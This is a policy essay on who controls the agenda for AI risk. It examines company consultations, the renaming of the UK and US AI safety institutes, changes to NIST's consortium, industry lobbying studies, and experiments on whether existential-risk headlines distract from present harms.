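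Anthropic's exercise went further than most surveys, because participants could add answers the organisers hadn't thought of and Anthropic trained a working model on the result. But participants had no right to replace the question Anthropic had chosen. Somebody who wanted to discuss how fast Anthropic should develop AI, or whether it should work with the military, would have been off topic.

OpenAI gave the organisers of its exercise more freedom. In 2023 it awarded ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. The teams could choose their own topics and methods, although OpenAI suggested some questions and chose the teams from nearly 1,000 applications. It said at the start that the results would not bind it. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people to compare possible chatbot answers and used their preferences to revise some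 of its written rules for models. Because these participants were judging the models' behaviour, they had no obvious way to object to a product's existence or to who profits from it.

Meta held a forum on generative AI in 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. More than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed proposals about how chatbots should treat users, such as whether chatbots should seem human. They read briefing materials, talked in small groups and put questions to experts. The questions gave participants some initiative, since they could ask about something the materials had left out. But the final poll measured their opinions on the proposals the organisers had prepared.

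Anthropic asked the broadest question when it surveyed 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about what they wanted from AI, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Users could say they wanted less AI, but people who avoid it altogether had no chance to explain why, because Anthropic only asked people who already used its product.

A reasonable defence of asking the public narrow questions is that engineers can use the answers. A company can train a model to follow a rule about giving medical advice, but it can't do much with a vote that AI should benefit everyone. It becomes a problem when the company presents the result as public consent to its plans, because nobody asked the participants about those plans. Public consultation doesn't have to be limited in this way, since some citizens' bodies set their own agendas.

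### The companies' case

Companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders can do. They hold secrets that would help competitors or criminals, and they have to make some decisions quickly. Their directors have legal duties that outside experts don't share. Advisers may also judge a decision more honestly if they didn't help make it.

Confidentiality is a better reason to choose advisers carefully than to keep them uninformed. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and its outside reviewers, who must keep its secrets, see nearly everything. A company that can do this can also show sensitive material to five or eight board members. It may have to withhold some details even from them, such as a customer's data, but that only limits the answers the board gets and is no reason to stop it from asking questions.

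The argument from speed is strongest against a power to delay. Requiring a 30-day outside review before each Anthropic Risk Report would take up between a sixth and a third of the time between reports, a serious disadvantage in a competitive industry. Companies also sometimes have to fix a dangerous fault the same day, but none of the disputed decisions at Axon, Meta and OpenAI was that kind of emergency. OpenAI announced its erotica feature months before the planned launch, so it had time to ask its new council first.

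Directors are legally responsible for what a company does, which gives companies a good reason not to hand decisions to an outside panel. If a panel of psychologists could veto products, it would be unclear who was responsible for a bad veto. OpenAI avoided this problem by giving its strongest safety power to a committee of foundation directors, who have their own legal duties. An ordinary advisory board can't easily copy that arrangement. But it can still ask questions, because directors who have to answer them remain free to reject the board's advice.

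Keeping advice separate from management is also, if anything, a reason to let advisers raise their own questions. An adviser who can discuss only what managers bring up depends on them more than one who can choose a subject. The risk is that members with a cause will flood the company with demands or use the board as a platform. A limit would deal with most of that risk. For example, the rules could let a third of the members, acting together, put up to four questions a year to the company and give it 30 days to reply in writing.

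Companies probably also resist even this because a written question about a danger is evidence that somebody warned them, though they seldom mention this reason. The document could turn up in a lawsuit after an accident, so a lawyer might well advise the company not to create it. It would be as useful as a standards committee's minutes to anyone trying to establish whether a company suppressed a question.

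## New names and changed remits at the AI safety institutes

A government has much the same power over its AI safety institute as a company has over an advisory board, because it writes the remit and can change it. Since early 2025, the British and American governments have both changed their institutes' remits and removed the word "safety" from their names.

| Body | Original name | Later names |
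|---|---|---|
| UK institute | AI Safety Institute (2023) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| US institute | AI Safety Institute (2023) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (by November 2026) |
| The US institute's research partners | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (2023) | NIST AI Consortium (May 2026) |
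| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (November 2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

A change of name could mean that ministers stopped work they disliked (suppression), or that they passed a subject to another body so that the institute could concentrate on the rest (specialisation). It could also mean that the same people carried on with the same work (relabelling). Suppression leaves no one responsible for the subject, whereas after specialisation another body should have people able to study it.

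In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order defines the new term by the existing legal definition of AI, so only the name has changed. Even this may have a small effect on agendas. In the industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. A federal official who wants a meeting about such systems now needs another name for them, because the official term covers all AI, including spam filters.

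### Britain drops bias and adds fraud

When the British institute opened in November 2023, at the end of the Bletchley summit, ministers promised that it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave four areas for the first tests:

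- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cyber crime or biological weapons
- societal impacts
- the strength of the safeguards around a system
- loss of control

The second area contained six subjects, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination. If the institute had divided its testing equally among the four areas, and then equally among the subjects in each, these two would have received about 8% of it (1/4 × 2/6). This is only a rough guide, because the government never published how the institute divided its effort, but it suggests that bias was on the agenda without being near the top.

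On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Freedom of speech was not among the subjects in the four areas, so excluding it did not change what the government had planned to test. Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

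Both statements can be true only if the institute had been doing very little on bias. Kyle took that position in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), saying the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since it opened, agreed that the focus had been on security from the start. But the institute's researchers had demonstrated class bias in a model in 2023, as Matt Clifford told MPs at the time. Bias may never have been central to the institute's work, but the government had publicised its research on the subject.

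Kyle (2025) gave his reasons for the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that it would match what the public expects of such an institute and that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI safely and responsibly.

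This is an argument for specialisation, and the 2023 paper supports it. The government argued then that only governments could run some national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. It also wanted the institute to concentrate on research that others could not or would not do. A university can check a commercial chatbot for bias, for example, but it can't compare the chatbot's answers with classified knowledge about weapons. This is the best argument for the change, and the government made it more than a year before the renaming.

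The argument is weaker for unreleased models. The institute was meant to test frontier models both before and after release, and outside researchers usually can't test them before release. Neither of the programmes Kyle named was, as he described them, a way to do so. So his department still dealt with bias in general, but the public body best placed to examine whether an unreleased model treats people unfairly no longer covered that question.

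The new remit also added subjects, with a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on crimes including fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. People suffer these harms today, so the remit covered present harms as well as possible future catastrophes. Loss of control stayed in the remit too. Kyle told both houses of Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with this. The subject that lost most was unfairness in a model's ordinary answers, which involves neither criminal misuse nor loss of control.

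Critics read the change in different ways. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the bodies whose work the government had planned to build on in testing for societal impacts. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute* treats the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to using frontier AI in defence. That goes further than the announcement, under which the laboratory would help assess risks. National security had been part of the AI Safety Institute's work since 2023.

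A British government that wanted good relations with Washington had an obvious reason to drop the subject of bias, which the new American administration disliked. The timing fits, but Kyle never mentioned this in his published reasons, and the argument about secret knowledge would have justified the change anyway. Specialisation is therefore the best explanation for dropping bias, though it left a gap in pre-release testing, and relabelling explains most of the other changes.

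The other four societal subjects were psychological effects, privacy, manipulation and persuasion, and the effects on democracy and trust. Kyle did not say whether the institute would keep or drop any of them, so it could have let one lapse without anyone having to announce it. That possibility deserves more scrutiny than it has had. On bias, a minister at least took responsibility for the decision.

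### America keeps the tests and changes their purpose

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In May 2024 the Biden administration gave it three goals: advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices, and support institutions and coordination in the field (NIST, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*).

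In February 2025, before the institute was renamed, the Trump administration was firing probationary employees throughout the government, and Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the institute was a target. Most of its employees were on probation simply because the institute was new. A government-wide policy like this could damage the institute whatever the administration thought about AI, so the firings alone are poor evidence of suppression. Axios also reported that the institute's employees had not been invited to the Paris summit, which is harder to explain by a general policy.

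The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the new name in June. He said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security", and that innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards". Despite this criticism, the Center's tasks are familiar: it would make voluntary agreements with developers, test their models for capabilities that might threaten national security, and help write voluntary standards.

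The Center was to focus its tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and the word "demonstrable" could exclude a good deal. In 2023 NIST had asked the institute's research partners to help evaluate capabilities that "could potentially cause harm". The difference matters for loss of control, which the new list doesn't mention. If testers may look only for risks that somebody has already demonstrated, they will struggle to study a danger that their own tests would be the first to show. The phrase "such as" leaves some room, and a director who wanted to study loss of control could probably justify it as a matter of national security.

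Lutnick also told the Center to assess rival countries' AI systems, look for hidden back doors in them, and track international competition. Another new task was to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This last task fits badly with testing. If the Center found a serious fault in an American model, publishing the finding would give foreign regulators an argument for the rules the Center is supposed to oppose.

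In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie called the change a continuation of the core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) thought it marked a pivot from reducing long-term risk and answering to the public towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie is right about model testing, which continued, but the results now serve the aims Carvao describes.

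### Seven missing entries

The best evidence about which subjects disappeared comes from the American institute's partners. In 2023 NIST invited companies, universities and other organisations to join a research consortium, and more than 280 eventually did. The press reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent these partners new instructions that dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted. In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the president's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their partners.

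NIST's lists confirm the removals. The first list appeared in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), and the later one is in the current invitation to join, which NIST last updated in October 2026.

| What happened | Areas of expertise |
|---|---|
| Kept (10) | Data documentation; metrology, the science of measurement; governance; system design; deployment; testing and evaluation methods; explainability; workforce skills; psychometrics; economic analysis |
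| Removed (7) | AI safety; trustworthy AI; responsible AI; AI fairness; socio-technical methods; red teaming; human-AI teaming |
| Added (1) | Security vulnerabilities |

The current list indicates that NIST removed fairness rather than renaming it. "AI Metrology" became "Super Intelligence Metrology", as the September order required, but there is no entry for "Super Intelligence Fairness", as there would be if NIST had only changed labels. The list can't show when NIST made the cuts, so the date of March 2025 still rests on the press reports.

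Some of the seven may continue under other headings, though fairness has no obvious successor. Red teaming is a way to find security vulnerabilities, so NIST has probably included it in the new entry. Nobody seems to have had a political objection to human-AI teaming, which suggests that some of the cuts were routine.

When NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026, it announced six task groups, including one on "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations". This group will work with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models. Despite the group's name, NIST's description doesn't mention discrimination. Someone whom a model has turned down for a loan may want to know whether people like her get turned down more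 often, which is a different question from whether an analyst has been given a wrong answer. A separate group on measuring AI's risks and impacts could study discrimination, if its members choose to.

NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security from the old consortium. So work on one of the administration's own priorities had also lapsed for a time, and an outsider who saw only the gap might have thought the work was being suppressed.

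The evidence on fairness is stronger than a gap in the agenda. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to revise its risk management framework, a voluntary guide that much of the consortium's work relied on, to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". Brookings, the Washington think tank, published a commentary calling this top-down censorship. Whether or not this was censorship, it was an order to remove subjects by name, and very few complaints about agenda control are backed by such an order. Its practical effect varied, and misinformation is again among the consortium's subjects, in the group that serves intelligence analysts.

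The administration presented this as removing a slant, because it wanted models "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The argument has some merit, since somebody has to decide which groups to compare and what counts as treating them equally, and including "AI Fairness" in the 2023 list was also a political choice. But the administration kept asking about bias while changing the word's meaning from unequal treatment of people to a political lean in a model's answers. NIST could measure both, and objecting to slant doesn't justify measuring only one.

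Fairness easily passes the first two of the four tests for a suppressed question, since NIST itself had asked for the work, and the order and the lists show how it was removed. Developers also gained, because a government-backed way to measure discrimination in their products became less likely. On the last test, Lutnick, unlike Kyle in Britain, named no other body to take over the subject. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that the agency never shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so outsiders can't tell how much research was lost. Suppression is still the best explanation for what happened to fairness on NIST's agenda.

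Later changes may be harder to spot. NIST now tells applicants that the consortium's activities can change with the government's priorities, and it promises the full list of them only to members.

### A testing framework nobody has published

By 2026 the Center was testing models before release under its agreements with the leading developers. In June an executive order on frontier models called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. The order gave the lead to the Treasury and the security agencies and left NIST with a consultative role.

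That choice of agencies is a decision about the agenda. Treasury officials will ask what a model could do to banks and payment systems, and security agencies will ask about weapons and cyber attacks. Both are good questions, but NIST's staff know more about whether a test measures what it is supposed to, and in a consultative role they can only advise on this.

The rest is mostly guesswork, because the White House finished the framework in August but did not release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information. The public knows that the scheme is voluntary and roughly how early the government can see a model, but not which risks the testers look for or what they do when they find one. Without the text, outsiders can't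 check whether the framework covers loss of control, and officials can't show them that it does.

The Center has become less transparent. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that White House officials had recently asked the Center's staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). An organisation chart would not show this, because the Center formally belongs to the Commerce Department. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the Center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

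None of this proves that anyone told the staff to avoid a subject. The turn towards security looks like specialisation, and there are good reasons to withhold some results, such as exactly how a model helped with a pathogen. But even if the Center is doing excellent work, secrecy limits what other bodies can put on their agendas, because a summit or a standards committee can't take up a finding it hasn't heard of.

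### The network changes the subject to method

The European Commission and nine countries, including Kenya, Japan and the United States, launched the international network in San Francisco in November 2024. They intended it to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Thirteen months later, they dropped "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* contains the word "safety" only in the network's old name.

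The official reason for the new name was that the science of measurement has to keep pace with the technology. British ministers added that public trust would help people adopt AI. The membership stayed the same, with Britain as coordinator, and the members were already technical bodies that compared ways of testing models. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network as having "re-focused" on the science of evaluation. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* recounts a later meeting in Seoul, where members worked on shared best practice. A name without "safety" may also have made it easier for the United States to stay, though no government has given that as a reason.

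Relabelling explains most of this, along with some specialisation in method. But the new name also shapes the agenda before members meet. When the subject is measurement instead of safety, they can more easily avoid asking each other which dangers they ought to test for and leave that choice to each government. A government that has stopped testing for fairness can presumably remain a member in good standing.

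## Do companies steer attention towards some AI risks and away from others?

Governments choose which dangers their AI institutes test for, and the companies that build the models try to influence the choice. Many critics think companies have pushed governments towards distant dangers. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, 2023) that the real threats were wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. An essay in the science magazine Undark asked why the people who profit from AI were leading the calls to worry about extinction, and suggested that pointing to a hypothetical threat costs them far less than dealing with present harms. A piece in Noema, another magazine, warned that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, researchers and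 the public.

These complaints amount to the distraction argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies influence which AI risks become policy issues.
2. They use that influence to favour some risks over others, usually distant catastrophes over present harms.
3. Officials have limited attention.
4. Present harms therefore get less attention than they otherwise would.

The philosophical analysis *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the argument that discussing extinction draws attention away from present harms, mainly because attention to those harms held steady or grew during the discussion. But it might have grown even faster otherwise. Companies could also be steering officials in a direction the critics haven't described.

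### How much influence companies have

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting as an important way for companies to influence American policy, more than named any other method. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners with officials, came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research in 10.

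One expert described companies holding workshops for policymakers to frame which harms counted as important. Another said companies draw attention to generated text and images, and so away from the use of AI in policing, surveillance and war. The same expert complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated images as the main measure of ethics, which leaves out effects on jobs and inequality.

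Interviews are a good way to learn about meetings that leave no public record, but they can't show how often companies succeed. Wei and colleagues chose interviewees for their expertise and availability, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also showed the experts a table of possible methods and asked which mattered, and people tend to pick more items from a list than they would name unprompted. Most of the experts did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy, or bent it to industry's benefit at the public's expense.

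Wei and colleagues also use "agenda-setting" broadly, to include lobbying that changes a senator's mind without taking anything off her committee's agenda.

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane said that the organisers of a UN agency's summit had made her cut slides from her keynote. Her paper with Angius and colleagues, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), lists 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture by AI companies and counts 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The results differed greatly between the 25 articles from the team's own collection of stories about capture and regulation and the 75 from a search of Reuters coverage around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits.

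| What the article reported | Own collection (25 articles) | Reuters search (75 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| People moving between government and industry jobs | 24% | 5% |
| The claim that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |

Lobbying appeared in about 12 of the 100 articles, and 10 of those came from the researchers' own collection. Labelling the articles required a lot of judgment. Two people read each article separately. Before they compared notes, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on.

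A count of news stories can show which tactics journalists report and which arguments accompany them, but not how common the tactics are, because a company that quietly keeps a topic off an agenda produces no story. Some of the 27 mechanisms, such as ignoring copyright law, aren't agenda control. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture takes place or what causes it.

Neither study estimates how much companies change the chance that officials take up a risk, which is what Dahl's measure of power would require.

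Congressional hearings provide more direct evidence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and they portrayed some kinds of regulation as unworkable or even anti-American. Yet one hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, so the industry's dominance among the witnesses did not keep present harms off the agenda. Senators also decide whom to invite, so the witness list reflects their choices as well as the companies' influence.

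Companies seem to have less of an advantage in written consultations. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on 40 American consultations about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies dominate the information regulators receive. But agencies write their questions before anyone comments, so these results reveal little about who chose the questions.

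In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry, according to figures Wei and colleagues cite. So many meetings very likely affect which risks officials think about, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Which way companies push

The arguments companies use most often have little to do with extinction. Birhane and colleagues found 11 recurring narratives in the articles, none of them about catastrophic risk. The most common claimed that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape and harms the national interest. The experts in the interview study also described companies invoking a race with China or the economic value of open-source models, and most of the experts worried that industry would get weak rules or none. People who fear a catastrophe have as much reason to dislike these arguments as people who want rules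 against biased software.

If companies wanted the law to concentrate on catastrophic risk, they could have supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers, and only for a narrow class of advanced models. Large parts of the industry fought hard against it, as the AI Now Institute points out. AI Now is a strong critic of the industry's influence over safety policy, so it had no reason to make companies look hostile to a safety law.

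A more convincing version of the charge is that companies use the language of safety to change what officials do about a risk. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) gives an example from the debate over SB 1047. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the young science of testing AI was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI had also called this science "nascent" in 2023 and urged the US government to help develop it. Yew and Judge think companies benefit from presenting their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises but too immature to support a law.

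This wording exerts control by turning a discussion of what duties developers should have into one about how to improve the tests. Yew and Judge found something similar in a dispute over data. Google wanted the EU to encourage privacy-protecting techniques, and argued that they would make it hard to give regulators direct access to datasets.

Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests or the privacy techniques fail to protect anyone, and they didn't measure whether the companies' arguments changed any law. The argument from immaturity may also be correct, since a law that requires a bad test could be worse than no law. SB 1047 was about advanced models, so if the argument weakened support for it, the language of safety worked against a safety bill, which is almost the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts.

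Other companies have openly played down catastrophic risk. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would fund political candidates who, like the firm, opposed "misguided regulatory policy". An expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this to mean the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. Another expert described industry figures who say that people who build AI, and so really understand it, are not afraid of it. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, an older commentary, counted thirty lobbyists at Meta. It also accused the investor Marc Andreessen's lobbyists of spreading the false claim that researchers had solved the problem of understanding how models work.

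Birhane and colleagues note that Andreessen Horowitz later joined Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, in backing a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. In September 2026, however, OpenAI's chief executive called for AI development to slow down, so the company does not have a single position for critics to attack.

The calls for restraint began on 12 September, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon quit the industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Amodei urged AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

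The CEOs' call for a slowdown is the best evidence that companies promote catastrophic risk as an issue, but the danger they described was near-term. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei warned swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. A slowdown would also be expensive for companies that earn money from new models, which makes the motive that Undark's essayist suggested less plausible.

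The agreement would require little of the companies if none of them slowed down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned that putting the agreement into practice would be harder than reaching it, and Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, pointed to other forces still pushing for acceleration. Wei and colleagues noted in 2024 that many companies supported regulation much more in public than in private. Coxon's resignation also suggests that the executives were partly responding to pressure from critics and their own staff. Nor did the executives control the government's response, as President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns.

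Some critics suspect a different motive, that big companies want strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public may end up serving the dominant firms whose expertise they depend on. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), however, argues that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for rules that would keep out rivals in recent decades, though they have often exploited existing rules. Only three of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews touched on using AI policy to affect competition. One expert thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

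There is better evidence that companies neglect dependence on AI, a present harm, than that they neglect bias. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents for seven families of American and Chinese models, published between 2022 and 2025, for words associated with different risks. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the beginning, and cyber attacks and weapons appeared more in the last two years. Addiction and deskilling, in which people lose abilities they hand over to AI, hardly appeared. Academic research had the same gap. Of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, only 10 dealt with threats to thinking or mental health.

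Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons. The law already requires companies to deal with discrimination, and users won't trust a product that insults them. Dependence is harder to detect because it develops over many conversations, and companies have no obvious economic reason to encourage people to use their products less. These explanations are plausible, but Chalkidis and Søgaard admit relying heavily on their own perceptions. Their keyword search also counted mentions, not staff or money, and didn't cover loss of control, so it can't show whether companies give that risk more attention than bias.

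The case of dependence is incomplete evidence of suppression. Academics and journalists had raised the problem, and companies gain when people use their products more, but no identifiable act kept it out of the documents. It may have been left out because it is difficult to measure. Even so, its omission fits the companies' commercial interests better than their supposed preference for discussing distant catastrophes over bias does.

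### Foundations and campaign groups

People who don't sell AI also pay to draw attention to particular risks. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and company executives signed it. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that this risk had come up at the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit that November.

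A campaign group published this statement and asked for the signatures, though critics often treat it as the companies' work because executives signed it. The executives no doubt made it more newsworthy. It's hard to say how much of the later official interest came from the statement, from its signatories or from ChatGPT, which had alarmed many people without any campaign.

Outsiders can also pay for the people who advise officials. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some government jobs exist only if a third party, sometimes a company, funds them. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was supporting AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The foundation had long treated catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. It had also funded work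 at RAND, the think tank where Wei held a fellowship.

Funders on the other side of the argument deserve the same scrutiny. Birhane's laboratory receives grants from the MacArthur Foundation, Luminate, an Omidyar group and others. The laboratory's list of capture mechanisms includes company funding of research but not foundation funding or pressure from campaign groups, so its study couldn't have found the influence of either, however large. Wei and colleagues asked only about industry, so neither study allows a comparison between companies and philanthropists.

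A funder rarely has to change anyone's mind, because it can find people who already share its concerns and fund them to work on those concerns. An expert in the interview study described companies doing this with academics, and foundations choose their grantees similarly. The researchers may be honest and their findings correct, but the funder has still helped decide which questions have a full-time expert.

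Unlike a company, a foundation usually has no product to protect from regulation, although its donors may own shares in companies that do. But voters can't remove its directors, and it has no customers to lose to a competitor. Its influence on the agenda depends on what officials would have worked on without its money. If a fellow it funds does work that nobody else would have done, the foundation has added a topic without taking anybody off another one, although the fellow's memo still has to compete for the senator's time.

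Groups other than AI companies, foundations and safety campaigners also have a stake in which risks officials discuss. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists universities, health care, lawyers, media companies and financial services among the interests that AI threatens. A lawyers' association, for example, would presumably prefer a hearing on unreliable legal advice from chatbots to a hearing on legal fees.

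### Limited attention and sudden shifts

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed an influential account of how scarce attention affects policy, beginning with *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). A government can deal with thousands of subjects at once by handing them to specialist committees and agencies, but its leaders can concentrate on only a few. Policy usually changes slowly while specialists are in charge, because the same people keep making decisions with the same understanding of the problem. When an accident, a scandal or a new way of describing the issue attracts leaders' attention, other committees claim a role, and policy can change more in a year than it did in the previous ten.

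Their best-known example is American nuclear power. After the Second World War, a small group of officials, legislators and companies promoted it as a source of cheap energy. By the 1970s, critics had persuaded many people to see it as a safety issue. More congressional committees, courts and state governments became involved, and the original group lost control of the subject.

Official American attention to AI safety has shifted just as suddenly. In June 2025 the commerce secretary complained about censorship and regulation when he renamed the AI Safety Institute. Less than a year later, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described the administration as having gone from dismissing safety concerns to something like "a mild panic". The National Security Agency was using an advanced model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, and the renamed institute was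 to review new models. The shift followed a change in what models could do. Companies had caused that change, but they could not easily control its political effects.

Baumgartner and Jones's work supports the premise that officials' attention is scarce, especially at the top, but it doesn't show which topics lose attention when a new one arrives. A hearing on loss of control might replace one on biased software, but it might equally replace one on farm subsidies. If leaders start to care about AI in general, both AI topics could get more time.

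A topic's share of AI safety papers can fall even if researchers aren't losing interest in it, because the total number of papers has grown. Chalkidis and Søgaard found about 600 such papers at leading conferences in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025. If a topic's share had fallen from 40% to 20% over that period, the number of papers on it would still have risen by two-thirds, from 240 to about 400.

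### What frightening headlines do to public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the distraction argument in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part in more than one experiment.

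The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

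The table gives the effects of the existential-risk headlines. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so some differences would have looked significant by chance, and the adjusted p-values allow for this. A low p-value means that a difference at least as large as the one observed would be unlikely if the headlines had no effect.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p |
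|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
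| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

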